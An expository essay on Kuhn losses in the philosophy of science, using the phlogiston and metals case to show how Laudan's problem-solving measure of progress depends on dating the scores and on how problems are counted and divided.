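# Counting Kuhn losses in problem-solving accounts of scientific progress

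## What a Kuhn loss is and why it raises a question of counting

A Kuhn loss is an explanatory success of an older scientific theory that its successor fails to keep. It is named after Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), an American physicist turned historian and philosopher of science, who held that large changes of theory usually involve some loss. Such losses matter mainly for the idea of scientific progress. If every new theory explained everything its predecessor did and more, each change would clearly be an advance. When a new theory explains new things but gives up old explanations, calling it an advance requires comparing the gains with the losses, which turns out to be hard.

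The idea is part of a general account of how sciences develop. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) argued that a mature science depends on a paradigm, the shared model solutions, concepts and standards that define a scientific community's problems and what would solve them. Newton's *Principia*, for example, gave physicists both laws of motion and worked examples of how to apply them.

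Most research is what Kuhn called normal science. Scientists take the paradigm for granted and use it to solve puzzles, much as a chess player tries out moves without questioning the rules. They solve many puzzles, but some remain unsolved. Kuhn called a puzzle an anomaly if scientists repeatedly fail to solve it even though the paradigm ought to handle it. Scientists tolerate most anomalies, but when enough troublesome ones accumulate, they lose confidence in the paradigm and someone proposes a different one.

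In a scientific revolution, a community replaces all or part of its paradigm with an incompatible one. Kuhn applied the term to small upheavals as well as large ones like the Copernican revolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions*, he thought a revolution could occur in a specialty of as few as twenty-five people, and that outsiders would take it for an ordinary addition to knowledge.

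### Where the name comes from

Midwinter and Janssen (2012) point out in *Kuhn Losses Regained* that Kuhn's book contains the idea but not the phrase. They define a Kuhn loss as an empirical or theoretical success of an earlier theory or paradigm that does not carry over to its replacement.

The phrase "Kuhn loss" seems to come from Heinz Post, a philosopher of physics at Chelsea College in London, and his 1971 article "Correspondence, Invariance and Heuristics". Saunders (1993), in *To What Physics Corresponds*, writes of "what Post calls 'Kuhn-losses'", and Hartmann (2002), in *On correspondence*, also discusses the term in connection with Post's article. Neither says outright that Post coined it.

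Oddly enough, Post used the phrase to argue that there are no such losses, or hardly any. He held that an acceptable new theory must turn back into its predecessor under the conditions where tests had confirmed the predecessor well. Hartmann puts the consequence in symbols. Let $S^*$ be the well-confirmed part of the old theory and $L^*$ the well-confirmed part of the new one. The thesis of zero Kuhn losses is then

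$$S^* = S^* \cap L^*,$$

which is to say that everything the old theory got right is among the things the new theory gets right. This is a version of cumulative retention, the requirement that a successor theory keep every explanatory success of its predecessor. Post's favourite illustration was the periodic table, which survived the arrival of quantum mechanics untouched. He admitted one exception in three hundred years of science, quantum mechanics itself, which does not strictly reduce to classical mechanics, and he put the blame on quantum mechanics for being incomplete.

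Post conceded that $S^*$, the successful part of the old theory, may look smaller to someone who holds the new theory than to someone who held the old one. If holders of the new theory draw up the list of successes, they can leave off whatever they cannot explain, which makes it rather easy to find zero losses. Hartmann, following the Kuhn scholar Paul Hoyningen-Huene, calls the neglected side the "loser's perspective" and says that, from this perspective, the old theory did have successes that the new one cannot account for.

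### Phlogiston and the metals

The standard example comes from eighteenth-century chemistry. Chemists then saw it as part of their job to explain why some substances are acidic, some are metallic and some burn easily. They explained these qualities by a small number of "principles", ingredients that gave a quality to whatever contained them. Phlogiston was the principle behind burning. They thought a body burned because it was rich in phlogiston, which it gave off as it burned.

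Phlogiston also explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do. As Kuhn describes the theory, each metal consisted of its own kind of earth combined with phlogiston, which was the same in all of them. The ores differed because their earths differed, and the metals had properties in common because they all contained phlogiston. Phlogiston chemists could also explain why burning carbon or sulphur produces acids, and why air in a closed vessel shrinks when something burns in it (the released phlogiston "spoils" the air's elasticity).

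Phlogiston theory had trouble explaining changes in weight. If burning drives phlogiston out, what remains should be lighter, but some substances, including metals, become heavier. Doppelt (2006), in *Scientific Revolutions*, holds that no phlogiston chemist managed to explain the gain within the constraints of the paradigm, despite serious attempts. Kuhn, however, thought the late versions of the theory were quite successful responses to its new rival.

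Antoine Lavoisier developed that rival. He reversed the earlier account of metals by treating the metal as the simple substance and the powder it leaves when heated in air as the compound. In his chemistry, a burning body combines with oxygen from the air, so it should gain weight. Early in the nineteenth century, John Dalton brought questions from physics and meteorology into chemistry, and his atomic theory explained the fixed proportions by weight in which substances combine. Doppelt notes that chemists had known little of many of these weight problems before Lavoisier and Dalton worked on them.

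The reversal caused the loss. If the metals are elements, they have no ingredient in common, so the old explanation, which depended on one, fails. Lavoisier offered no replacement. His opponents complained that chemists who gave up principles for laboratory elements were discarding explanations already achieved and taking refuge in a name. Most did not hold out for long. According to Chang's *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, the broadly accepted view is that European chemists changed sides suddenly and almost unanimously, although Joseph Priestley, the best-known holdout, never did.

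Chemists then adjusted their expectations. For much of the nineteenth century they did not hold it against a chemical theory that it failed to explain the qualities of compounds. Anyone could still have put the question about metals into words, Doppelt observes; it had merely stopped being a question that a good theory had to answer. (It returned, with answers, in the twentieth century.)

### What does not count as a loss

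Some writers use "Kuhn loss" more broadly. The definition Hartmann quotes from Hoyningen-Huene covers lost problems, a narrower field of research and more specialisation, as well as lost explanations. Anyone counting solved problems needs a stricter definition, because scientists often drop questions they never answered.

The ether is an example of a problem that was abandoned without having been solved. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light waves must travel through a material medium, and designing a mechanical model of it was a standard problem for some of the ablest of them. James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory of light gave no account of such a medium and made one harder to provide. Physicists gave up trying in the early twentieth century. Kuhn presents this right after the metals, as a second case of changing problems and standards. But Saunders points out that no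 ether model ever satisfactorily reduced the theory of light to mechanics. If one had, he says, abandoning the ether would on the face of it have been a Kuhn loss. Since none did, there is no solved problem to subtract. In the case of the metals, by contrast, Kuhn says explicitly that chemists had "both asked and answered" the question, and that they lost "an achieved solution" in the change.

Gravity involves both an abandoned question and what look like lost solutions. Aristotle and Descartes had both offered a cause of falling, while Newton described the attraction and left its cause open. Physicists who accepted the *Principia* looked for a mechanism, failed to find one, and by the middle of the eighteenth century mostly agreed that matter attracts matter by its nature. They had abandoned the question of mechanism. The older explanations look more like lost solutions, though that depends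 on whose standards one uses. Aristotelians had said that a stone falls because its nature drives it towards the centre of the universe, and this was once a serious explanation. By Newton's time, the scientists who explained everything by the shapes and motions of particles had come to regard it as a play on words. A change of paradigm can therefore change whether an explanation counts as a solution or as mere words.

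A corrected solution is not a loss either. Phlogiston chemists could explain why the air in a closed vessel shrinks when something burns in it. Lavoisier replaced their explanation with a better one, that the burning body takes up part of the air. Something similar happened on a larger scale when Einstein's theory replaced Newton's. According to relativity theory, Newton's equations will agree with any measurement we can make as long as bodies move slowly compared with light, or $(v/c)^2 \ll 1$. Kuhn denied that this makes Newton's theory a special case of Einstein's, because the word "mass" has changed its meaning (Einstein's mass, unlike Newton's, can turn into energy). But he granted that the argument explains why Newton's laws ever seemed to work. Concepts can change this deeply without a Kuhn loss, which occurs only if the new theory leaves unexplained something that the old one explained.

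### Losses and progress together

Kuhn made two claims that are in tension. He held that revolutions bring losses, to which scientists are "peculiarly blind", partly because textbook writers keep only the parts of older work that bear on present problems. He also held that science progresses through its revolutions, and in a 1969 postscript he called himself a "convinced believer in scientific progress". He meant that later theories are better than earlier ones at solving puzzles, since he rejected the idea that they get closer to the truth.

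A sceptic might object that the second claim is easy to make, since the side that wins a revolution will naturally call the result progress. Kuhn raised this objection himself and thought it partly right. He denied that it could be the whole explanation, although he also came close to treating the scientific community's judgement as the best criterion there is. If "progress" is to be more than the winners' name for what happened, the new paradigm must really have done better than the old one at something.

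Suppose the old paradigm solved the set of problems $O$ and the new one solves the set $N$. If $N$ contains all of $O$ and something more, the new paradigm is ahead and no counting is needed. A Kuhn loss means that $O \setminus N$, the set of problems that only the old paradigm solved, is not empty. If the new paradigm also solves problems that the old one did not, neither set contains the other, so containment cannot settle which paradigm is ahead. The problems that both solve cancel out, which leaves $N \setminus O$ to be compared with $O \setminus N$. In the chemical case, the first set contains weight relations and combining proportions, and the second contains the common properties of the metals. Saying that one side outweighs the other requires some measure, if only a rough one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* entry likewise concludes from his account that the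 puzzles gained must exceed the puzzles lost in number and significance.

According to the same entry, Kuhn later held that a new theory must keep nearly all of its predecessor's power to solve quantitative problems and may lose only some qualitative explanations. This would reduce the difficulty but not remove it, since anyone who accepts the qualitative losses has already judged them less important. The history also does not fit this limit perfectly. Midwinter and Janssen describe a loss in the physics of the 1910s. A substance's refractive index usually rises with frequency, but in certain ranges it falls. Classical theories correctly placed these ranges around the frequencies that the substance absorbs. Theories built on Niels Bohr's early quantum model of the atom placed them around the orbital frequencies of the electrons, which are usually quite different. Clear experimental evidence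 had favoured the classical result all along. Gains in explaining spectra apparently made up for the loss until Hendrik Kramers repaired the fault in 1924.

Kuhn wrote that if both sides shared one list of problems and one set of standards, scientists might settle the matter by "some process like counting the number of problems solved by each". He thought they never quite share either, and he called this lack of a common measure incommensurability. It covers disagreement over which problems a theory must solve and what counts as solving them, words that both sides use in different senses, and, most obscurely, the idea that the two sides work in "different worlds".

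Early critics took Kuhn to mean that nobody can compare rival paradigms at all, and replied that theories with no common subject would not be rivals. Doppelt defends a milder reading, on which the two sides can share much of their language and data, and even some of their standards, yet still disagree about which phenomena matter most. On this reading, each side has good but not compelling reasons for its view. Even this milder disagreement makes counting difficult, because the two sides may disagree about which problems to count. Lavoisier's followers could understand what phlogiston chemists said about metals and still deny that the question it answered was one chemistry had to solve.

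All of this concerns the later judgement that the change was an advance, not how scientists choose sides during a dispute, when Kuhn thought that promise counts for more than past achievement. Anyone who bases that judgement on solved problems, as the philosopher Larry Laudan did when he defined progress by their number and importance, has to say what counts as one problem and how much each problem matters. The phlogiston chemists' success with the metals could count as a single solution, or as one for every property that metals share. Kuhn raised the question of importance when he asked, "Which problems is it more significant to have solved?" He thought that nothing inside normal science could answer it.

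## Laudan's account of progress and where a lost problem enters it

The philosopher of science Larry Laudan set out his account of progress in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) and, more briefly, in the essay *A Problem-Solving Approach to Scientific Progress* (1981). He held that science aims to solve problems, and that it progresses when later theories solve them more effectively than earlier ones. His measure of progress does not depend on whether theories are true. In *The Philosophy of Progress* (1981), a reply to critics of the book, Laudan argued that nobody could recognise a true theory or even tell whether a new theory was closer to the truth, and that it is irrational to pursue such a goal. Laudan (1997) still wrote that scientists should care mainly about a theory's ability to solve empirical problems, which others might call its explanatory or predictive power.

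Kuhn had left most of the measuring of progress to the judgement of the scientific community. Laudan tried to define what a problem is, what solves it, and how to weigh gains against losses. We can use his definitions to work out what happens to a problem that an old theory solved but its successor does not.

### Empirical problems and anomalies

In Laudan's account, an empirical problem is something that a community believes about the world and thinks needs explaining. The supposed fact need not be true, and a true one is not a problem until somebody wants it explained. Koertge (1978), in *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, found this too generous. Her example was a neighbour who thinks little green men are riding on his corn-picker and wonders why. He has an empirical problem by Laudan's definition, but she said that the scientific problem is surely why he sees little green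 men.

For Laudan, a theory solves an empirical problem if a description of the puzzling state of affairs follows logically from the theory and the particular circumstances, or initial conditions. For example, Newton's theory, together with the fact that the earth spins, entails that the earth bulges at the equator. The phlogiston chemists' explanation of why metals are alike fits this definition well enough, since the likeness follows from what their theory says about the metals' common ingredient. Phlogiston does not exist, but Laudan did not require a theory to be true, or even well confirmed, to solve a problem.

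Nor did he grade solutions. Koertge wanted to distinguish a good solution from a bad one, and Laudan replied that this would lead him in a circle. He judged theories by the problems they solve, so he could not first ask whether a theory was any good in order to find out whether it had solved something. He was happy to call Einstein's account of free fall better than Newton's, but he meant only that Einstein's theory as a whole is the more effective problem-solver. (He also conceded that the definition covers only deductive explanations, and that nobody had worked out a statistical version.)

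Laudan used "anomaly" differently from Kuhn, and from the many philosophers who applied the word to an observation that contradicts a theory. He did not hold a problem against a theory if no theory had solved it. This makes some sense, because until somebody explains a phenomenon, it is often unclear whether it is genuine or which science should explain it. But once one theory solves a problem, that problem becomes an anomaly for any theory in the same field that does not. As Koertge summarises the rule, theories get minus points for failing to solve empirical problems that their rivals have solved.

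A theory can therefore have an anomaly without getting anything wrong. Lavoisier's chemistry, for example, left the common properties of metals unexplained but entailed nothing false about them.

### Conceptual problems

The other kind of problem is conceptual. A theory has an internal conceptual problem if its concepts are vague, or if it is circular or inconsistent. It has an external one if it conflicts with another theory or doctrine that people have good reason to hold. According to Koertge's summary of the book, this may be a well-tested scientific theory, a metaphysical picture of the world, a view about proper scientific method, or an ethical theory or ideology. Laudan thought conflicts over method were the most frequent cause of scientific controversy. Koertge noticed that in most of his examples, someone proposed a theory about unseen entities when the accepted methodology discouraged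 such theories.

The role of ideology caused the most trouble for Laudan's account. Koertge took the account to imply that it had been rational to mark Galileo, Darwin and Mendel down somewhat for contradicting well-entrenched beliefs. Krips (1980), in *Some Problems for "Progress and Its Problems"*, likewise objected to counting conflicts with non-scientific theories merely because people perceive those theories as rational. Laudan answered Koertge that theological, social and political doctrines may be used to judge a scientific theory only to the extent that they are empirically well founded, which he thought each of them had been at some time.

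Laudan considered conceptual problems at least as important in the history of science as empirical ones. A theory can therefore be an advance by removing a contradiction, even if it explains no new facts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change*, a theory with less empirical support than its predecessor can still count as progress.

*Laudan's Problem Solving Model* (1993) describes a case in which chemists preferred the theory with more conceptual problems. Lavoisier had attributed acidity to oxygen. His theory had one major conceptual problem, which was to explain why compounds without oxygen, such as hydrogen chloride, are acids. Justus von Liebig's theory, which linked acidity to hydrogen, had three, but chemists preferred it from 1840 to 1885.

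This would refute Laudan only if he counted nothing but conceptual problems and gave them all equal weight. Liebig's theory may have made up the difference on other problems. The example also shows how hard it can be to tell conceptual problems from empirical ones. The acidity of hydrogen chloride looks like an ordinary fact that needs explaining. If Liebig explained it and Lavoisier did not, it was an anomaly for Lavoisier's theory in Laudan's sense, and so an empirical problem.

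### Effectiveness

Laudan's counterpart to a paradigm is the research tradition, a long-lived set of assumptions about what exists and how to study it, within which particular theories come and go. He allowed traditions to change more than Kuhn allowed paradigms to. Some Newtonians gave up the principle that all matter has inertial mass, and Laudan still counted them as Newtonians. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if scientists can give up any assumption, it becomes hard to say when they have modified a tradition and when they have replaced it. This matters less for counting problems, because particular theories solve them. A tradition's standing depends on how effective its theories are, and one theory can lose a solution that another had whether or not both belong to the same tradition.

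The effectiveness of a theory is the number and importance of the empirical problems it solves, less the number and importance of its anomalies and conceptual problems. If the importance of a problem is its weight, and $S$, $A$ and $C$ are the total weights of a theory's solved problems, anomalies and conceptual problems, then its effectiveness is

$$E = S - A - C.$$

Progress is an increase in $E$. Scientists should accept the most effective tradition available, though they may reasonably pursue a less effective one that is improving faster.

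Yafeng Shan, a philosopher of science, gives the example of one theory that has solved 50 problems and has 10 outstanding, and another that has solved 10 and has 50 outstanding. If every problem has equal weight and neither theory has conceptual problems, the obvious calculation is to subtract the outstanding problems from the solved ones. The first theory then scores $50 - 10 = 40$ and the second $10 - 50 = -40$, so the first is clearly better at solving problems.

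The sum counts every outstanding problem as an anomaly, but for Laudan an outstanding problem is an anomaly only if another theory has solved it. If these two theories have no other rivals, their scores depend on which problems each has solved, and that cannot be determined from the totals of 50 and 10.

### Why Laudan gave up cumulative retention

Laudan argued against cumulative retention as a requirement for progress in *Two Dogmas of Methodology* (1976), a year before the book. In his reply to critics, he said the requirement rests on confusing a sufficient condition with a necessary one. A theory that keeps all the old solutions and adds new ones is an advance, but a theory might also be an advance because it explains a larger number of important problems than its predecessor, even if it fails to explain some that its predecessor did.

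His main evidence was historical. He wrote that successor theories do not "always—or even usually—retain all the explanatory successes of ...". The change from Descartes's astronomy to Newton's is a good example, and hardly anyone would deny that it was an advance. Descartes supposed that a whirlpool of fine matter carries the planets round the sun, which explains why they all travel in the same direction and in nearly the same plane. Gravity would hold a planet in orbit whichever way it went round, so Newton attributed such regularities to God's design instead. But he also showed that whirlpools could not produce the planetary motions Kepler had described, and he explained the motions of comets and planets by the same force.

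The argument depends on that last judgement, because one could otherwise conclude from the loss of explanations that science does not progress. Laudan called this inference the "Feyerabend gambit", after Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher known for attacking the idea of a scientific method, and rejected it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, his 1977 method started from firm judgements about particular cases, such as that by 1800 it was rational to accept Newton's mechanics and reject Aristotle's, and required any theory of rationality to agree with them. The article objects that he listed only seven such judgements, and that many quite different theories would fit them. Seven do seem enough to refute the claim that progress requires cumulative retention, since a single clear case of progress with a loss refutes it.

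Post asked a new theory to keep only the well-confirmed part of the old one, so he could have denied that the planets are such a case by arguing that the whirlpools were never well confirmed. Laudan could not say this, because his definition of a solution ignores confirmation. With this lower standard, he counts more successes for old theories than Post does, and therefore more possible losses when a new theory replaces an old one.

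Laudan also objected on logical grounds to Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos's proposal to prefer the theory with the greater content, roughly the one with more consequences. Every theory has infinitely many consequences. Comparing them by number is like asking whether there are more multiples of two or of three, since both lists are endless and neither contains the other. Laudan concluded that one can say which theory has more content only if one entails everything the other does, which rarely happens. He thought this condition was the source of the unrealistic demand for cumulative retention.

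Laudan argued that a theory has only finitely many solved problems, because it gets credit only for entailing states of affairs that someone has already observed. One theory can therefore have solved more problems than another even if each has solved some that the other has not. Koertge had objected that every theory solves infinitely many problems, and Laudan replied that she had confused the problems a theory could solve with those it had actually solved.

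R. G. Collingwood, an Oxford philosopher and historian, had taken the opposite view of losses. In *The Idea of History*, published after he died in 1943, he described history as a series of acts, each creating a new problem for the next. He held that people make progress if they solve the new problem without losing the solutions they already had. If they lose any, the loss cannot be weighed against the gain.

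This seems too strong. If a theory explained a thousand new things and lost one minor explanation, almost any way of weighing them would favour the theory, but Collingwood would still have to withhold judgement. The objection is much more serious when gains and losses are closer. The fact that the lists are finite does not answer it, and Laudan admitted that he still needed unambiguous criteria for what counts as one problem and how much each problem matters.

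### How a loss enters the sum

Laudan's formula has no separate entry for losses. A problem that the old theory solved and the new one does not is missing from the new theory's list of solutions, and it also counts as an anomaly for the new theory because a rival has solved it. Every problem that only the new theory solves counts against the old theory in the same way.

Let $B$ be the total weight of the problems that both theories solve, $G$ the weight of those only the new theory solves (the gains), and $L$ the weight of those only the old theory solves (the losses). Suppose the two theories are each other's only rivals. The new theory has solved problems weighing $B + G$ and has anomalies weighing $L$. The old one has solved problems weighing $B + L$ and has anomalies weighing $G$. Writing $C_{\text{new}}$ and $C_{\text{old}}$ for their conceptual problems,

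$$E_{\text{new}} = B + G - L - C_{\text{new}}, \qquad E_{\text{old}} = B + L - G - C_{\text{old}},$$

and therefore

$$E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}} = 2(G - L) - (C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{old}}).$$

An empirical problem that only one of the two theories solves counts twice in the comparison, because it raises that theory's score and lowers the other's by the same amount. This applies to the new theory's gains and losses alike. A conceptual problem affects only the score of the theory that has it. Including more rivals would not change the result, because a problem that only a third theory has solved lowers both scores equally.

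Suppose that the old and new theories have 20 solved problems in common, the new one solves 8 that the old one doesn't, and the old one solves 5 that the new one doesn't. If all problems weigh the same and there are no conceptual problems, the old theory scores $25 - 8 = 17$ and the new one $28 - 5 = 23$. The new theory leads by 6, twice its net gain of 3 solved problems.

If the two theories' conceptual problems weigh the same, the doubling doesn't affect which theory leads, because $2(G-L)$ and $G-L$ always have the same sign. If the weights differ, it can. Suppose the new theory's conceptual problems weigh 4 more than the old theory's. By Laudan's formula, the new theory still leads by $6 - 4 = 2$. If each gain and loss counted only once, it would be behind by 1.

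This is a strange result for Laudan, who thought conceptual problems at least as important as empirical ones, and nothing he wrote suggests that he intended it. A defender could cancel the effect by doubling the weight of every conceptual problem, but then the choice of weights would decide close cases. The comparison also depends on how one classifies a problem. The acidity of hydrogen chloride counts once against Lavoisier's theory if it is a conceptual problem for that theory, but twice in the comparison if it is an empirical problem that Liebig solved.

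On Shan's numbers, the new theory leads by 80 whether it keeps all of the old theory's solutions or none of them. Suppose the theory with 50 solutions replaces the one with 10 and keeps all 10, so that it gains 40. Neither theory has solved the new theory's 10 outstanding problems, so they are not anomalies, and the new theory scores 50. The old theory scores $10 - 40 = -30$. If the new theory keeps none of the 10, the scores are 40 and −40, as in the simple sum.

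$G - L$ equals the new theory's total of solved problems minus the old theory's, whatever the overlap. A theory that keeps 10 of its predecessor's solutions and adds 40 leads by as much as one that loses those 10 and adds 50, so the formula gives no extra penalty for losing a solution. This is reasonable if all that matters is how much a theory can explain. Someone who thinks that giving up an explanation is worse than never having had it would need an extra term.

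All this assumes that both sides would list the same problems, and Laudan's definition of an empirical problem makes that doubtful. Koertge applied the definition to phlogiston and wrote that the oxygen chemists were not particularly interested in the essence of metals, so they felt no loss when they gave up the old explanation. She also wrote that most phlogiston chemists did not think the gain in weight on burning deserved explaining. (Doppelt's report that some of them made serious attempts to explain it suggests that she overstated this.) If each community includes only the problems it cares about, the phlogiston chemists can leave out $G$, the oxygen chemists can leave out $L$, and each side finds itself ahead.

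Laudan's rule about anomalies offers some protection against this, but only when there is a rival theory. Lavoisier's followers could not remove the problem about the metals from the list just by losing interest in it, because a rival theory had solved it and other chemists still wanted it solved.

### When the old theory is no longer a rival

Laudan stated the rule in two ways. In the 1977 book, a problem that any theory has solved is from then on an anomaly for every theory in the field that fails to solve it. In the 1981 essay, it is an anomaly only if a viable rival has solved it. The two versions give the same result while two theories are competing, but differ after one has won. Under the later version, the common properties of metals stopped counting against the new chemistry once phlogiston theory was no longer a serious option, so the new theory's score rose by $L$ even though no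 chemist had explained those properties.

The old theory's score also depends on the date. Before its rival appeared, nobody had solved the problems in $G$, so they were not anomalies for it. It lost that much effectiveness when the new theory arrived, without any change in what it could explain. Leaving conceptual problems aside, the new theory's lead therefore depends on when one takes each score. With the same numbers as before ($G = 8$, $L = 5$), it comes out as follows:

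| Old theory's score taken | New theory's score taken | Lead of the new theory | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new theory appeared | While they were rivals | $G - 2L$ | −2 |
| Before the new theory appeared | After the old theory dropped out | $G - L$ | 3 |
| While they were rivals | While they were rivals | $2(G - L)$ | 6 |
| While they were rivals | After the old theory dropped out | $2G - L$ | 11 |

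A later scientist might naturally make the calculation in the bottom row. It compares the defeated theory, with all its anomalies, to the accepted theory as it now stands, and so gives each loss half the weight of each gain. The tendency to overlook losses, which Kuhn blamed on textbooks, can thus come from a seemingly harmless choice of dates. The top row has the opposite bias, and in the example it makes the new theory look like a step backwards.

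Laudan's own principles favour scoring both theories at a time when they were rivals. *On the Intertheoretic Competition Hypothesis* (1988) quotes him as saying that all evaluations of theories and traditions "must be within a comparative context". He added that what matters is how a theory does against its competitors. One could also drop anomalies and compare only the totals of solved problems. That gives $G - L$, which always has the same sign as $2(G - L)$.

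The 1977 version of the rule avoids the trouble with dates on the new theory's side, because it counts a loss until someone solves the lost problem again. But it may count too many losses. Kepler explained why there are exactly six planets by fitting the five regular solids between their orbits. Modern astronomy has no such explanation, and this is no defect, since there are not six planets. Laudan's definition of an empirical problem excludes this case because nobody now believes the supposed fact. The definition would also exclude the question of why metals are alike, at least for most of the nineteenth century, when chemists still believed that they were alike but no longer expected their theories to explain it. It thus treats the two cases in the same way, even though astronomers corrected a false belief, while chemists gave up their question because they had accepted a theory that could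 not answer it.

### Anomalies that do not refute

The derivation depends on Laudan's claim that a problem can count against a theory without contradicting it. He presented such problems as a class of anomalies that his predecessors had overlooked. Krips argued that several of Laudan's supposedly new claims, including this one, either already belonged to the traditional view or could be made part of it.

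One way to do so would be to treat a theory as including a claim about its own scope. Suppose Lavoisier's chemistry includes, besides its statements about particular substances, the claim that it accounts for the main chemical properties of all of them. Its failure to explain why the metals are alike contradicts that claim. The anomaly is then an ordinary refutation of the claim to completeness, and no new class of anomalies is needed.

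This can affect the sum as well as the name of the anomaly, because scientists can give up a claim to completeness. If chemists said that their science dealt with composition and combining weights, and not with why metals shine, the metals would no longer refute their theory, and $L$ would disappear from their side of the comparison. Nineteenth-century chemists did something close to this. Under Laudan's rule the loss would have counted against them as long as phlogiston theory remained a viable rival in the same field, however modestly they described their aims. His version is therefore harder on a theory that has lost something. But it works only if the two theories belong to the same field, and a chemist who has narrowed the aims of chemistry can say that the question about metals no longer belongs to it.

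## What counts as one problem

Laudan's formula requires counting solved problems, so it assumes that problems come in units. Koertge objected that every theory solves infinitely many problems. She had in mind a difficulty Popper had met when he tried to measure the content of theories by the questions they answer.

Popper wanted to show that Einstein's theory has more content than Newton's. One way he tried was to put a question mark after every statement that follows from a theory, so that "the earth bulges at the equator" becomes "does the earth bulge at the equator?", and treat the whole set of questions as the theory's content. Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, explains why this fails, drawing on three 1976 articles in which the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum attacked five of Popper's definitions of content. A theory has as many questions as consequences, so counting the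 questions is no more useful than counting the consequences. Neither set can contain the other if the two theories contradict each other, as when Newton's theory entails itself but Einstein's does not entail it.

Laudan avoided having to count infinitely many problems by counting only what someone had already observed. Koertge had found another way for him to avoid this. On Laudan's account, a problem exists only if somebody is puzzled, and people can be puzzled by only a few things at once.

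The number of problems a theory solves depends on how we divide them up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* entry gives the example of the orbit of Mars. Newton's mechanics solves one problem if we ask for the orbit, and infinitely many if we ask where Mars is at each moment. If we count only observed positions, as Laudan's reply suggests, the number is finite, but an astronomer can double it by observing Mars twice as often.

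The backward motion of Mars can be counted as one problem or as several. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every 26 months it slows down, stops, moves westward for a while and then turns eastward again. Laudan credited Ptolemy's astronomy with explaining this. We could count that as one solved problem, or as two, because the planet both stops and reverses. We could also count about 47 for a century of records, because each reversal is an observed state of affairs.

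Koertge also asked whether an almanac solves problems about when the moon will be full. If every full moon is a separate problem, an almanac might solve as many as a theory of the moon's motion. If there is just one problem, why the moon has phases, the almanac solves none. One could disqualify the almanac because it only lists what it should explain, but we still wouldn't know whether the theory had solved one problem or hundreds.

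A few pages before arguing that the sets are finite, Laudan admitted that he lacked the means to settle what counts as one problem and what counts as several. "We need unambiguous criteria for individuating problems and for weighting their relative importance", he wrote. He thought Bayesian methods might help, although they seemed to him to beg more questions than they clarified, and he called his account a sketch of a model. But his rule was to prefer the theory that solves more problems, and nobody can apply it without such criteria.

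### Splitting a problem can reverse the result

Suppose a new theory solves 6 problems that the old one did not, and loses 2 that the old one had solved. If all problems weigh the same and we ignore conceptual problems, the new theory leads by 6 to 2. Now suppose someone divides each of the two lost problems into four. The new theory has lost 8 solutions and trails by 6 to 8, although neither theory has changed. (Laudan's formula doubles the difference between gains and losses, which doesn't affect who leads.)

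This works for any numbers, as long as there is at least one loss. Let the new theory gain $g$ problems and lose $l$, and divide each lost problem into $k$ parts. The new theory then leads only if

$$g > kl.$$

If $l$ is at least 1, any $k$ larger than $g/l$ puts the old theory ahead. Supporters of the new theory can respond by splitting the gains. Dividing each of the 6 gains into three would restore their lead, at 18 to 8, until supporters of the old theory split their problems again.

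Splitting problems can reverse the ranking whenever there are both gains and losses, and those are the only cases in which anyone needs to count. If $l = 0$, the new theory has some gains and no losses however finely anyone divides the problems, and if $g = 0$, the same holds for the old theory.

People can split one problem into several in good faith. Metals shine, bend without breaking, stretch into wire and conduct heat, and a chemist could list these four likenesses separately. The fixed proportions in which substances combine could likewise count as one problem or as a separate problem for every compound.

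Conceptual problems are no easier to count. *Laudan's Problem Solving Model* counts three problems for Liebig's theory of acids and one for Lavoisier's, treating the acidity of all the hydrogen halides as a single problem. The four common hydrogen halides are the compounds of hydrogen with fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine. If each is a separate problem, Lavoisier's theory has four to Liebig's three, and the chemists' preference no longer conflicts with Laudan's account. Treating the four as one family is more natural, but the objection to Laudan depends on it.

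One response is to divide a problem's weight among its parts. If a lost problem weighs 1, each of its four parts weighs a quarter, and the new theory still leads by 6 to 2. Any other division gives the same result, so the number of problems no longer affects it. Laudan's "number and importance" becomes importance alone, and the new theory leads only if the 6 gains really matter more than the 2 losses.

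It also assumes that a whole problem is only as important as its parts added together, which is doubtful. Many philosophers value a theory for explaining different things together, as Newton's theory did with the motions of the planets and of falling bodies. A phlogiston chemist could say that explaining four properties of metals by a single ingredient was worth more than four unrelated explanations. We could count this extra value by making the likeness of metals a fifth problem, but that is another decision about how to divide problems.

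### Questions that the new theory rejects

So far both sides have recognised the same questions, but some questions make sense to only one side. A phlogiston chemist could ask how much phlogiston iron contains, but Lavoisier could give no amount because he denied that phlogiston exists. As Koertge reports, Grünbaum pointed out that the oxygen theory cannot answer such questions and can only "obviate" them by challenging what they presuppose.

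If phlogiston chemists had answers to such questions and we counted them all as losses for the new theory, we would also have to count its matching gains. For example, Lavoisier's chemistry can answer how much oxygen is in the powder that iron leaves when heated in air, a question that phlogiston theory obviates. Each theory would get credit for describing its own ingredients, and a theory could raise its score by inventing more of them. A demonologist who assigned a demon to every disease would have answered a question about each disease that modern medicine obviates, but it would be absurd to count those answers as explanatory successes that medicine has lost.

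A better test is to remove the rejected assumption from the question and see whether a fact remains that both sides accept. "Which common ingredient makes the metals alike?" assumes a common ingredient. Without that assumption, the question becomes "Why are the metals alike?" Lavoisier's followers agreed that metals are alike but had no explanation for it, so this is a real loss. "How much phlogiston does iron contain?" is not a loss, because no such fact remains once we remove the assumption that phlogiston exists.

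Sometimes the new theory answers the old question once a false assumption is removed from it. "Why does a stone seek the centre of the universe?" becomes "Why does a stone fall?", which Newton answered with gravity, so his theory corrected a solution rather than losing one. It also matters whether the old answer still works for the revised question. Kepler's account of why there are exactly six planets doesn't help explain why there are as many as there are, because he had the number wrong.

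The test can show that there has been a loss, but not how large it is. A follower of Lavoisier could accept that gold and copper both shine, but deny that their likeness is a further fact that needs a common explanation. His list of unanswered questions would then differ from a phlogiston chemist's, even though neither list mentions phlogiston.

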